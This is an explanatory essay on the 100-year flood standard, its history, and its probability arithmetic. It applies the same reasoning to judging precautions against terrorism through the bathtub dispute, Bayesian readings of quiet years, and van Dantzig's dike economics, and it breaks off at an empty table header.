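# The 100-Year Flood as a Model for Planning Against Terrorism and Other Rare Disasters

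## What a 100-year flood is and how it became a building standard

Engineers build drains, bridges and houses on flood plains to withstand storms that come on average once in 50 or 100 years, so in most years nobody needs the protection. Some writers argue that people should judge precautions against terrorism and other rare disasters the same way, and that a few years without a disaster do not mean the precautions are excessive.

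A flood plain is the land beside a river or coast that is under water when the river or sea is high. Hydrologists describe a flood there by its annual chance, the probability that a flood at least that large happens at that place in any one year. The return period is one divided by the annual chance. A 100-year flood is a flood with an annual chance of 1%, which gives a return period of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 years. Engineers who size a drain or a culvert (the pipe or box that carries a stream under a road) usually start from rain instead. They pick a design storm, which is rainfall of a stated rarity, and make the drain or culvert large enough to carry the water off. The design level is the size of event that a structure or rule has to withstand.

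The words "or larger" make the 100-year flood a threshold, so any larger flood, such as a 500-year flood, also counts. The label also applies only to a specific place. If a storm hits one branch of a river and misses the other, it can cause a 100-year flood at a bridge on that branch but only a 10-year flood below the point where the branches meet.

### Storms and floods

A 100-year storm is defined by an amount of rain, and a 100-year flood by a flow or height of water. *Floods*, a primer from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that gauges American rivers, gives examples of return periods for rainfall and river flow. If a place has a 1 in 50 chance each year of getting 6.60 inches of rain in 24 hours, that rainfall has a return period of 50 years. If a river has a 1 in 100 chance each year of carrying 15,000 cubic feet of water per second past a gauge, that flow has a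 return period of 100 years. The return period for rainfall depends on duration as well as amount, since 6.60 inches in an afternoon is much rarer than 6.60 inches in a day, while the one for river flow is based only on the highest flow of each year.

The USGS gives three reasons why a 100-year storm may not produce a 100-year flood. A rain gauge measures one spot, and the storm that drenched it may have left other parts of the river's basin dry. Dry soil absorbs rain that would run off saturated soil into the stream. The effect of a storm also depends on how long it lasts and how large the basin is, so half an hour of 100-year rain affects a basin of one square mile far more than one of fifty. A large flood can also occur without a 100-year storm. Melting snow can cause one with little rain, and two tributaries that each carry a 25-year flood at the same time may produce a 100-year flood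 where they join.

Street drains and small streams rarely have decades of flow records, so engineers estimate their flows from rainfall. They choose an annual chance, look up the rainfall total that has that chance of being exceeded over a duration suited to the small catchment, estimate how much of it will run off the roofs, roads and soil, and size the pipe for that flow. The method assumes that a storm of a given rarity produces a flow of about the same rarity, which is a fair approximation for a small paved area but a poor one for a large river basin.

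Someone building a house needs to know how high the water will rise, and that height does not increase in proportion to the river's flow. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, the water reaches 20.6 feet on the gauge at a flow of 36,600 cubic feet per second. At 56,400 cubic feet per second, about 50 percent more, it reaches 22.85 feet.

### The chance over many years

Suppose that the annual chance is *p*, that it stays the same, and that one year's floods have no bearing on the next year's. The chance of getting through a single year without the flood is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years:

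1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the 100-year flood over 30 years, 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.74, which leaves 26%.

| Annual chance (return period) | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (10 years) | 65% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2% (50 years) | 18% | 45% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% (100 years) | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.2% (500 years) | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |

A house in the 100-year flood plain has about one chance in four of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, a common length for American home loans. Robert Holmes, formerly the coordinator of the USGS's flood programme, explains the risk to buyers this way in the USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

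A builder can also solve the formula for *p*. To keep the chance of flooding over a building's 50-year life to 10%, *p* must be about 0.2% a year, a return period of some 475 years. Over a century, the chance that a 100-year flood overtops "100-year protection" at least once is 63%, so people who take the term to mean that a building is safe for a century are badly mistaken.

The formula gives a 1% chance of a 100-year flood every year, regardless of when the last one came. The name also misleads people into thinking that a river that flooded last year is safe for the next 99. A river that has gone sixty years without a 100-year flood is not overdue either. In any given century, a river has a 37% chance of no 100-year flood, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of at least one within 69 years is 50%.

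Real rivers are just as irregular. Holmes cites the Embarras River in Illinois, where the 10-year flood is a flow of about 31,100 cubic feet per second. Over 98 years of records, the gaps between floods above that size averaged about 10 years but ranged from 4 to 28.

The hydrologist Richard Vogel describes the opposite error in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*. Some people take 1% as the chance of a larger flood over the whole hundred years, when that chance is nearly two in three.

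All of these figures are for one place. Across 1,000 places far enough apart that their floods are independent, there should be about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 hundred-year floods a year, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 23,000. The USGS runs more than 7,500 river gauges, so on average about 75 of them should record a 100-year flood each year. Neighbouring rivers flood together, so the true count varies widely between wet and dry years, but this does not change the average. News of a "100-year flood" somewhere in the country every spring is not by itself evidence that hydrologists have miscalculated, and neither is the fact that someone can live to old age on one river without seeing such a flood.

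### How the United States settled on 1%

Until the 1950s, American flood policy relied mostly on levees, channels and reservoirs, and each agency had its own standard for how large a flood they should hold. Michael Robinson of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) traces this history in the background papers to the ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004), which came out of a forum held by state flood-plain managers on the 1% standard. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that manages the Tennessee River, designed for a "maximum probable flood" and the Army Corps of Engineers for a "standard project flood", but neither standard was much help to a town deciding where to allow houses.

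The geographer Gilbert White had explained why towns should make such decisions. "Flood losses are largely acts of man," he wrote in his 1942 doctoral dissertation, because people build where rivers flood. The Natural Hazards Center, which he founded, still quotes the line. The dissertation set out eight ways of adjusting to floods. Besides flood-control works, they included raising the land, changing its use and insurance. But a rule about where and how people build needs a boundary on a map, and drawing that boundary requires choosing the size of flood it represents.

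By the early 1960s, there were too many competing flood standards. The TVA gave towns a "regional flood", which it put at about the 50-year level or above. Later analysis found that it ranged from a 10-year to a 1,000-year flood depending on the river, according to the forum's report, also titled *Reducing Flood Losses* (ASFPM Foundation, 2004). The Soil Conservation Service used the 25-year flood in rural areas and the 100-year flood in towns. Connecticut used a multiple of the average annual flood. The USGS published the 50-year flood but was reluctant to estimate the 100-year flood because that meant extrapolating beyond its records. The Corps and the TVA agreed to use the 100-year flood.

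Federal flood insurance forced a national decision about which flood to plan for. *Troubled Waters* (Knowles and Kunreuther, 2014) recounts that private insurers had abandoned flood cover after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in August 1968 to fill the gap. The Act offered federal insurance to places that controlled building on their flood plains, but it did not specify which flood marked the edge of the plain. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which ran the programme at first, asked the University of Chicago for advice. The university invited about 50 researchers to a seminar on 16–18 December 1968, which White chaired.

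One working group chose which flood to use as the standard. Nick Lally recalled, in remarks Robinson quotes, that it deliberated for about a day and a half. The group settled on the 100-year flood as a compromise that everyone present could support, and had no time for economic analysis. Richard Krimm, later a senior official of the programme, remembered the 100-year flood as a midpoint between people who wanted the 500-year flood and people who wanted the 50-year flood or less. John Sheaffer, who had worked with White on federal flood policy, recalled that there were no data on 100-year floods but that the figure had "a nice sound". One member wanted to let localities depart from the standard, but the others did not want to complicate a new and badly needed programme.

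In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White*, White said that the officials "initially had to have some figure to use" and that the TVA's work suggested a moderately reasonable one. He came to regret the single number and would have preferred different criteria for different situations.

These are memories, some recorded decades later, and one insider's account suggests the choice was better informed. Francis Reilly, who worked on the programme's insurance side from 1973, points out that a federal study of 1966 had already calculated insurance losses for bands of land from the 0-to-5-year zone to beyond the 100-year line, and found extreme differences between them. The two versions are compatible. The experts knew that risk fell steeply with distance from the river, but they had not worked out what it would cost to regulate building as far as the 100-year line,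 or what the country would gain by stopping there rather than elsewhere.

Rarer floods cover more ground, so a standard based on a rarer flood protects more houses but also puts more land under building rules. Holmes describes the 1% flood as an attempt at a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too much.

The standard became compulsory in stages. Federal rules of 1969 used the 100-year flood for mapping but required communities only to take it into account. A September 1971 rule based the programme's building requirements on it. Many communities objected, and in 1973 they took their case to the Senate. Savannah testified that floods had caused only $10 million of damage there since 1900, while meeting the 100-year standard would cost between $100 million and $700 million.

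Savannah based its argument on 73 years of flood damage, but the formula gives a 48% chance that a place will go 73 years without a 100-year flood. The city's damage total was therefore weak evidence about the flood the rule was designed for, though the city may still have been right that the rule cost too much.

The Senate committee found the 1% standard reasonable, and resistance faded. In 1977 President Carter extended the standard to federal projects generally. When the Reagan administration ordered a review, FEMA collected 105 comments, which overwhelmingly favoured keeping the standard. FEMA again made no attempt to compare costs with benefits. In 2004 Rutherford Platt, a geographer who had spent years on flood policy, called the standard a durable political compromise "between worst case and routine flood hazards". Specialists still dispute whether the cutoff is in the right place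 and whether there should be one at all.

### What the standard asks of builders and owners

The Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) that local governments join the programme by choice and must adopt minimum flood-plain rules in return for their communities' access to federal insurance. FEMA, which now runs the programme, maps the land that the 1% flood would cover. Regulations call this flood the "base flood", a term officials introduced in the 1970s because they thought "100-year flood" misled people.

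Within the mapped area the local government has to require a permit for any development. The current federal minimum, in eCFR's *Flood plain management criteria for flood-prone areas*, then depends on the kind of building and where it stands:

- A new house must have its lowest floor, basement included, at or above the level of the base flood. The same goes for an old house that the owner substantially improves.
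- A shop or office may instead be watertight below that level, with walls strong enough to resist the pressure of the water.
- In the floodway, the channel and adjoining land that must stay open to carry the flood, nobody may build or dump fill unless an engineering analysis shows that it will not raise the flood at all. Elsewhere on the plain, where the community has not yet marked out a floodway, all development together may raise the base flood by no more than one foot.
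- On coasts exposed to waves, new buildings stand on pilings or columns, with the underside of the lowest floor's supports at or above the flood level. Any walls below must be light enough to break away without bringing down the house.

Some communities require more than the minimum. A separate federal housing standard required two feet of clearance above the base flood, but *Waived Flood Protection Standards* (2026), from the environmental advocacy group PEER, marks that requirement as waived.

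Owners with a federally backed mortgage on property in the mapped area of a participating community must buy flood insurance, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *A Brief Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program*. The programme now has more than 22,000 participating communities and 4.55 million policies, according to the same service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Congress keeps the programme going through short extensions, and the latest runs out on 11 December 2026, NAHB reports in *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

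The line on the flood map encloses houses with different risks. A house on the outer boundary has a 1% annual chance of flooding, while a house on lower ground near the river may have a 5% or 10% chance. Holmes's one-in-four chance of flooding over a mortgage is therefore a minimum for houses built at ground level on the plain. A floor raised to the base flood level also stays above smaller floods, such as the 10-year flood, so an owner on the low ground may benefit from the extra height every decade or so.

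### Design levels from street drains to dams

A house at the 1% level is in the middle of a wide range. The right-hand column below gives the formula's result for a working life of 50 years.

| Structure | Typical American design level | Chance of an event that size or larger in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Drainage on local roads (Oklahoma) | 5 to 10 years | over 99% |
| Drainage on busier secondary roads (Oklahoma) | 25 years | 87% |
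| Interstate highways and their underpasses | 50 years | 64% |
| New houses on mapped flood plains | 100 years | 39% |
| Hospitals and other critical facilities in federal projects | 500 years | 10% |
| Large dams upstream of towns | probable maximum flood | no stated chance |

The road figures come from the State of Oklahoma's *Design storm selection guidelines*, which sort roads by importance and traffic. A collector road, which gathers traffic from local streets, gets 10-year drainage if it carries up to 3,000 vehicles a day and 25-year drainage if it carries more. A minor arterial road gets 25-year drainage up to the same count and 50-year drainage above it. A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, sets the 50-year flood as the minimum design flood for the through lanes of interstate highways but sets no minimum for the ramps. It also requires engineers to weigh construction costs against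 risks and to consider the effects of a flood above the design level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011), a highway's design flood by definition leaves the road dry.

The level of protection rises with the harm a failure would do. When a storm overwhelms the drain on a country lane, drivers take another route until the water falls. An engineer can accept that a drain built for the 10-year storm will probably overflow within a decade, because putting a bigger pipe under every lane in the state would cost more than the flooding does. Flooding does more harm in a house, where it ruins the floors, the wiring and much of what the family owns. In a hospital it can kill patients, and it shuts the building down when the town most needs it, so federal guidelines issued in 1978 called for protecting such buildings against the 500-year flood.

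Dams are treated differently because a dam that fails causes its own flood. The reservoir rushes down the valley all at once, onto people who may have settled there because the dam made it seem safe. For large dams above towns, engineers commonly design for the probable maximum flood rather than a flood with a set annual chance. This is the largest flood they think the region's weather and terrain could reasonably produce, and they estimate it from physical causes. Planners used a similar method in the 1950s for the levees and floodways of the lower Mississippi. They took three real storms from 1937, 1938 and 1950, made one of them 10% heavier, moved another 90 miles north and rotated it, and assumed all three arrived three days apart. Dutch sea defences use return periods, but of up to 10,000 years.

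Protection against the worst failures is the least likely to face the flood it was built for. A county engineer will see nearly every local drain overflow at some point in a career. Nine in ten hospitals built at the 500-year flood level will go 50 years without a flood that high, and a large dam's spillway may never carry the flood it was designed for.

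## The view that a quiet spell does not show protection to be excessive

A culvert built for the 50-year storm looks too big in most years. The chance that no such storm comes is 82% over ten years and still 60% over 25. A county that takes ten years without one as proof of waste and puts in a smaller pipe is making a mistake, because a culvert big enough for the 50-year storm should rarely fill.

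Applied to terrorism, the argument is that because attacks that kill thousands of people are rare, even a country that has prepared for one at the right level will go through most years without one. In those years its precautions will look like wasted money whether it has prepared too much or just enough, so the quiet years do not show which it has done.

No early writer seems to have made this argument in terms of 50-year or 100-year storms. It combines several ideas, including the engineers' habit of ranking dangers by rarity. The blogger Steven Den Beste explained that habit in *The Thousand Year Disaster* (2002), published on USS Clueless a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He wrote that within any one area, the more dangerous a threat is, the less often it comes. His example of a "thousand year storm" was the typhoon that struck Portland, Oregon, in October 1962.

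About a week after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the security analyst Stephen Gale, in *Hurricane Katrina and Terrorism*, used the failures of hurricane planning as a model for planning against terrorist attacks. Strong hurricanes had hit the Gulf Coast before, and researchers had simulated quite accurately what one would do to New Orleans, but planners did not act as though one would eventually come. Gale noted that terrorists, unlike hurricanes, choose to attack, a difference that some critics think makes the comparison invalid.

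Among officials, Michael Chertoff, then the US Secretary of Homeland Security, came closest to the full argument in *Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff at the University of Pennsylvania* (2008). He said that after a disaster the country spends heavily on preventing the next one, but as the memory fades, people decide they are spending too much and let the protection decline. Seven years after September 11, he was hearing that the problem was over. He had heard much the same on the Gulf Coast that summer, when some residents saw no need to flee Hurricane Gustav because Katrina was three years in the past. He also said that owners resist raising their houses above flood level because they pay immediately, while the benefit may come in 50 years, after they have sold. Cato Unbound's *The Practicality of Instructing about Terrorism* (2009) likened alertness to a vaccine that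 needs refreshing, though how people actually behave after a quiet spell is a question for psychological studies.

Chertoff had a department and its budget to defend, but his complaint about the quiet years rests on arithmetic, so readers can check it without trusting him.

### Terrorists, chairs and the choice of a start date

The best-known essay on the subject is *Terrorists vs. Chairs* (2016), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to a Washington Post article, according to which Americans since September 11 had been no more likely to be killed by terrorists than by falling televisions and furniture. Alexander recalled seeing a graph of this kind on Twitter, along with a copy edited to start slightly earlier. By his figures, terrorism killed an average of 5 to 10 people a year if the count starts on September 12, 2001, but 200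 a year if it starts two days earlier, which is at least 20 times as many.

Alexander argues that for some hazards, outliers (values far from all the others) do most of the harm. He is replying to people who leave September 11 out because it was an outlier. One of his readers counted 3,161 deaths from terrorism in the United States between 1996 and 2016, and 2,998 of them, or 95%, happened on September 11.

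Alexander makes the same point with the Haitian earthquake of January 12, 2010, which killed about 100,000 people by his figure. If the count starts on January 13, earthquakes kill fewer Haitians than furniture does, because the many tremors after that date were all harmless. Starting on January 11 gives about 15,000 deaths a year over the six and a half years to his essay, which he rounds to 20,000. A reader added that the previous major earthquake at Port-au-Prince was in 1770. Spread over the 240 years between the two, 100,000 deaths make about 400 a year, which is probably the most useful of the three figures, although far fewer people lived there in 1770.

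The average death toll from influenza can change even when nothing has happened. Alexander put the ordinary toll at 20,000 deaths a year worldwide and the toll of 1918 at 100 million, so in 2016 the average over the previous hundred years was about a million a year. Three years later, 1918 would drop out of the observation window, the stretch of years used for the count, and the average would fall to 20,000 with the virus as dangerous as before. Readers pointed out that 20,000 was roughly the American toll, and that the World Health Organization put the worldwide toll at 250,000 to 500,000. His point still holds with those figures, but the average falls by a factor of three to five rather than 50. Another reader suggested giving each year a little less weight than the year after it, which would avoid the sudden drop. The analyst would then have to choose how fast the weights shrink, and that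 choice is as arbitrary as the choice of a start date.

Alexander also averages the deaths from disasters that have never happened. If a giant asteroid strikes every ten million years and would now kill a billion people, asteroids kill an average of 100 people a year. A friend of his worried about terrorists with a stolen nuclear weapon. One such attack a century, with three million dead, would average 30,000 deaths a year. This is the weakest part of the essay, because the average depends on a frequency that nobody has measured, and would fall to 300 if the attack came once every 10,000 years.

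The essay ends by listing terrorism alongside earthquakes, pandemics and AI as dangers whose worst cases people ignore. Alexander grants that people probably overestimate terrorism, even counting September 11.

He also says that neither start date is fair, and the side that favours precaution needs to take this as seriously as its opponents do. Suppose an attack that kills 3,000 people has a 2% chance of happening each year, which makes the long-run average 60 deaths a year. Someone who starts counting the day before such an attack and continues for 15 years gets an average of 200 deaths a year, more than three times the true figure, while someone who starts the day after will most likely get zero. If no second attack comes, the first person's average takes 50 years to fall to 60.

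Both people used the disaster to choose their start date. A better window begins at a date chosen for another reason, such as the year when reliable records start or the danger changed. For terrorism, Alexander leaned towards 1985, around when he thinks jihadist terrorism began, but he admitted that others could defend 1776 or 2000. He also thought that September 11 had probably changed both the terrorists and the security services, in which case no earlier window is a good guide.

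Starting a count just before a disaster has another fault, which another of his readers noticed. If a thousand kinds of disaster each happen once in a thousand years, about one of them happens every year. People who always start counting from the latest disaster will always believe that its kind is common. The political scientist John Mueller (2002) suggested in *False Alarms* that September 11 might be an example. In the previous century, fewer than 20 terrorist attacks had killed as many as 100 people, and none had killed more than 400. He wrote that the attacks could turn out to be an aberration, though nobody could prove it.

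### The bathtub dispute

Comparisons between terrorism and household accidents predate Alexander's essay, and some avoid the fault he found. In a 2004 article for the Cato Institute, Mueller counted Americans killed by international terrorism, including on September 11, from the late 1960s, when the State Department began keeping records. The total was about the same as for lightning, car accidents caused by deer, or allergic reactions to peanuts. Time's *Why We Shouldn't Exaggerate the Scale of Terrorism* puts an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 4 million counted from 1970, and 1 in 50 million counted from September 11. The start date makes a twelvefold difference, but even the higher risk is tiny. Henderson (2018), reviewing a book by the economist Alan Krueger, reports a lifetime risk of 1 in 69,000, compared with 1 in 88 for a car accident.

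In 2017 Britain's Royal Statistical Society named 69 its international statistic of the year. Lawnmowers kill that many Americans in an average year, while immigrant jihadists kill two. Our World in Data's *Is it fair to compare terrorism and disaster with other causes* (2018) describes the argument the award started over whether these causes of death should be compared.

The columnist Janan Ganesh called such comparisons the "bathtub fallacy", a phrase Justin Fox took up in *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is* (Bloomberg View, 2017). Fox objects that terrorism threatens civil order in a way that slippery baths do not, and that baths are useful. His third objection is statistical. Household accidents are many, small and unrelated, so their yearly total hardly changes, while terrorism has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the harm. Fox quotes Baruch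 Fischhoff, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, as saying that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong."

Lawnmower deaths vary little from year to year because the accidents are independent. When many people each run a small, separate risk, the yearly total typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. For 69 deaths this is about 8, so the total should be between 50 and 90 in nearly every year. A few years of records are enough to measure the danger, and no single lawnmower accident will kill 3,000 people. The imaginary attack, which kills 3,000 people and has a 2% chance of happening each year, averages 60 deaths a year. That is close to the lawnmowers' 69, but on average 49 years out of 50 have no deaths. An analyst who looks at 25 years of records has a 60% chance of seeing no sign of the danger.

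The planning professor Ernest Sternberg drew the same contrast in *Take the Risk Seriously*, an article in The New York Sun. He called car accidents and bathtub drownings accumulations of disconnected events. He also pointed out that by 2005, no hurricane had flooded New Orleans for quite a while.

If the tail is heavy enough, there may be no stable average. A short blog post, Llamas and My Stegosaurus' *rare events*, gives a hypothetical example in which an attack on the scale of September 11 happens every 50 years, one ten times as deadly every 500 years, and one a hundred times as deadly every 5,000. Each size of attack adds about 60 deaths a year, so the annual average is about 60 over 50 years, 120 over 500 and 180 over 5,000, and it keeps rising as the window gets longer. In reality the rise must eventually stop because the world's population is finite. Whether real attacks follow such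 a pattern is harder to establish. One of Alexander's readers fitted a curve to worldwide records and found that most of the deaths came from attacks that killed 10 to 100 people, which would make outliers matter less than he supposed.

Fox's objection shows that a short-run average is unreliable, but not that the true risk is higher than the average. He also thought that some Americans feared terrorism more than was reasonable. Mueller's count from the 1960s is still a fair record of what had happened by 2004, but it is not a measured rate like the one for lawnmowers.

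### What 25 quiet years can show

Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and 25 years then pass without one. The chance of 25 quiet years is 0.99^25, or 78%, if the first analyst is right, and 0.999^25, or 97.5%, if the second is right. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now weight them by these probabilities. This lowers the first analyst's chance of being right only from 50% to 78 ÷ (78 + 97.5), or 44%.

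| Quiet years | Chance of silence if the danger is 1 in 100 | Chance of silence if it is 1 in 1,000 | Odds between the two, starting from 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 48:52 |
| 25 | 78% | 97.5% | 44:56 |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 39:61 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 29:71 |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 14:86 |
| 330 | 4% | 72% | 5:95 |

It takes about 330 quiet years to favour the rarer rate by 20 to 1. A statistician ruling out the 1% rate at the usual 95% level needs about 300, because the chance of *n* quiet years at that rate, 0.99^*n*, stays above 5% until then. Over any shorter period, people's opinions depend mostly on what they believed at the start. Someone who favoured the rarer rate by 9 to 1 at first favours it by about 11 to 1 after 25 quiet years.

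A quiet spell is evidence against frequent dangers. A disaster with a 1-in-10 chance of happening each year has only a 7% chance of not happening for 25 years, and by then an analyst can rule out an annual chance above about 11%. When Chertoff spoke in 2008, however, only seven years had passed. The chance of seven quiet years was 48% for a 1-in-10 danger and 93% for a 1-in-100 danger, so the quiet alone could not have shown that the problem was over, as some people had told him.

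The arithmetic also can't show that the danger is real. If the 1-in-100 danger is compared with no danger at all, which would make quiet certain, instead of with a 1-in-1,000 danger, the odds after 25 quiet years are again 44:56. An official could use the culvert argument to defend a precaution against anything, and no quiet spell of ordinary length would refute it, so the reason for taking the danger seriously has to come from something other than this argument.

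Engineers have other evidence of flood risk, including decades of rainfall records and measurements from neighbouring rivers. For terrorism, Sternberg proposed counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and using intelligence about what hostile groups want and can do. By his count, attempts at mass political murder in New York, successful or not, had averaged around one a year since 1993. In Britain, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said in November 2006 that the service had stopped five major conspiracies since the London bombings of July 2005 and was following 30 more plots. These figures are a much better guide to the danger than a run of years without a bombing. But outsiders can rarely check them, and not every plot would have succeeded.

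The same kind of evidence can also lower the estimate of a danger. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that astronomers had found around 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide whose paths cross the Earth's orbit, and that none of those mapped was on course to hit it. An estimate averaging 100 deaths a year is therefore much too high for the next century. Astronomers learned this by looking for the asteroids, and could not have learned it from a period without impacts, however long.

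People can also see a quiet spell where there was none if they define the danger narrowly enough. Chertoff (2008) gave an example in an earlier speech at Harvard. In 1996 Congress ordered a system for tracking foreign students from countries that the government listed as sponsors of terrorism. Universities objected, and Congress never funded it, partly because no foreign student had yet carried out a terrorist attack. But terrorism as a whole had not been quiet. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and an official intelligence estimate of July 1995 had predicted more attacks in the United States. Chertoff believed that the system could have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, though nobody can now test this.

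### The tiger-repelling rock

One of Alexander's readers told a story about a country where tigers kill almost nobody until a truck full of escaped tigers crashes and the animals kill a lot of people. The government then lines every street with tiger-repelling rocks, and tigers again kill almost nobody. The head of tiger prevention, whose best friend owns the rock company, says the country must keep buying rocks.

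The story is aimed at people who take a quiet spell as proof that a precaution works. Chertoff did this at the University of Pennsylvania when he credited the absence of attacks to "all of the hard work that was done". A quiet spell supports his conclusion no better than it supported his critics'. If the chance of an attack without protection is 1 in 100 a year, the chance of 25 quiet years is 78% with useless protection and 100% with perfect protection. Someone who began by thinking the protection equally likely to be useless or perfect should, after those 25 years, put the probability that it is perfect at only 56%.

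Readers of Henderson's review argued about this in 2018. One suggested that greater vigilance had prevented a second September 11. Another replied that he could just as well claim that his football team won because he watched its games. A third said that the government probably kept many foiled plots secret, so outsiders could not know how well vigilance was working. The second reader took this as another reason for doubt.

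A culvert is easier to judge than a security measure because it does not stop the rain. A rain gauge records every storm, so an engineer can tell whether a year had no storm or had one that the culvert carried. A security measure that works may stop an attack before anyone outside the plot knows of it. One of Alexander's readers observed that if officials had refused the right visa applications before 2001, nobody would ever have learned what they had prevented. The same reader had paid for life insurance for many years and did not think that still being alive meant the money was wasted. But an insurance contract specifies the payout, and there is no such guarantee of what a security measure will stop.

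The best answer to the objection is to compare protected and unprotected places in the same disaster. Chertoff saw such a contrast in eastern Texas after Hurricane Ike in 2008, where some owners had put their houses on 14-foot pilings after an earlier flood. He walked past many houses that the storm had crushed, then came to about half a dozen on pilings that were undamaged. The sample is small and he was not running a study, but the same water had reached both groups, and a useless precaution would not have produced that difference.

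Evidence also comes when something close to the design event occurs. The Old Joining Dots Blog (2005), summarising a magazine article on disaster prevention, reports that the trans-Alaska oil pipeline was built to withstand earthquakes and leaked no oil when one of magnitude 7.9 struck nearby in November 2002. The blog also notes that operators had raised the Thames Barrier, which protects London from high tides, 80 times in 23 years. They thought the city needed it each time, but London would not necessarily have flooded 80 times without it, since some of those tides might have stayed below the river walls.

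Terrorism offers fewer chances of this kind, but officials can test a precaution without waiting for an attack. Gale recommended exercises in which one team plays the enemy and another defends. Such an exercise can show that a measure would have failed against a real enemy, though not whether one exists. A reader of Alexander's essay thought that American airport screening had done badly enough in 2015 to suggest it would have failed. A good result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the methods that the attacking team thought of.

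Foiled plots are useful evidence if the authorities publish enough about them. The number of arrests alone is little help in judging any one precaution. That requires knowing whether the precaution exposed the plot, how close the plotters were to carrying it out, and whether they could have done it without help from a police informant. Another of Alexander's readers suspected that the police or intelligence services had infiltrated some of the more ambitious plots from the start, and perhaps orchestrated them. Such plots are weak evidence of how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

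A precaution can pass all these tests and still cost too much. Kenneth Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, agrees with Fox about averages but adds that measures against terrorism have their own costs and risks, which may outweigh their benefits even when they work. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* calculates that to justify its cost, the increase in American security spending would have had to stop 167 attacks a year that would each have done $1 billion of damage.

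## The view that protection must be worth its cost

A county that chooses to build a culvert for the 50-year storm rather than the 100-year storm accepts that the road will sometimes flood. Some people draw a lesson of restraint from this. They argue that a disaster does not show that a precaution was too weak, just as ten quiet years do not show that it was excessive, and that anyone who wants more protection has to explain why the extra is worth its cost.

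Steven Den Beste used the comparison to argue that protection must be worth its cost in a 2002 post on USS Clueless about thousand-year storms, which answered people who blamed the World Trade Center's designers for its collapse. Terry Oglesby, a structural engineer who had attended seminars on how the towers failed, objected to the blame, and Den Beste, also an engineer, agreed. He wrote that the public expects a guarantee of perfect safety, which does not exist and would cost more than people would pay if it did. The customer specifies how rare an event a structure must survive. A stricter requirement makes the structure slower to design and more expensive to build, and engineers who had to rule out every failure would never finish.

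Den Beste's example was the dams on the Columbia River, which he said would survive the ten-thousand-year flood but not the million-year flood. As the last ice age ended, a dam of glacial ice in Idaho gave way, and a lake of some 500 cubic miles, about as much water as Lakes Erie and Ontario combined, drained in two weeks. He saw no point in strengthening the dams, because a flood big enough to destroy them would do so much other damage that their failure would add little.

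That is true of the ice-age flood but not of every flood above the design level. A 20,000-year flood might spare most of the towns below a dam but break the dam, and the water from the reservoir would then destroy them. Den Beste also gave no figures for cost or damage. His argument shows that the towers' designers had to limit how much protection they provided, but not that they chose the right limit. The builder of a flimsy tower could make the same defence. Finding the right limit means adding the cost of protection to the cost of disaster, as a Dutch mathematician had done for dikes in the 1950s.

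### Van Dantzig's rule for dikes

On 1 February 1953, a storm flooded the south-western Netherlands. It killed more than 1,800 people, broke the dikes in 67 places and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent another such flood. That October, the head of the hydraulic laboratory at Delft asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig published the answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

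Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built each dike to hold the highest flood anyone had seen there. In 1939 an engineer named Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the chance of a tide reaching a given height fell by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre. The pattern showed no upper limit, so every dike has some chance of being too low. Van Dantzig admitted that "flood prevention" in his paper's title was somewhat misleading, because the Dutch could only choose how much risk of flooding to accept.

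Suppose that engineers raise a dike by *X* metres. Starting the work costs a fixed sum *I*, and each metre costs *k*. A flood that overtops the dike causes a loss *V*. The annual chance of such a flood is now *p*₀, and each metre of dike multiplies it by e^(−α), so after the work the chance is *p* = *p*₀e^(−α*X*). The expected annual loss is then *pV*. To cover that loss every year for ever, the country would have to set aside *pV*/δ today, where δ is the discount rate, the yearly return on money put aside. The whole cost of living behind the dike is therefore

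*I* + *kX* + *pV*/δ

Raising the dike slightly adds *k* per metre to the building cost and takes α*pV*/δ per metre off the cost of future floods. While the second figure is larger, the engineers should keep building, and they should stop when the two are equal. Setting *k* = α*pV*/δ and solving for *p* gives the best annual chance:

*p* = *k*δ/(α*V*)

If each extra metre of dike height costs $20 million and makes a flood ten times rarer (α = 2.3), and the discount rate is 4%, then *k*δ/α is about $348,000. Dividing this by the loss from a flood gives the annual chance of flooding to aim for.

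| Loss from one flood | Best annual chance | Height compared with the first dike | Expected annual loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
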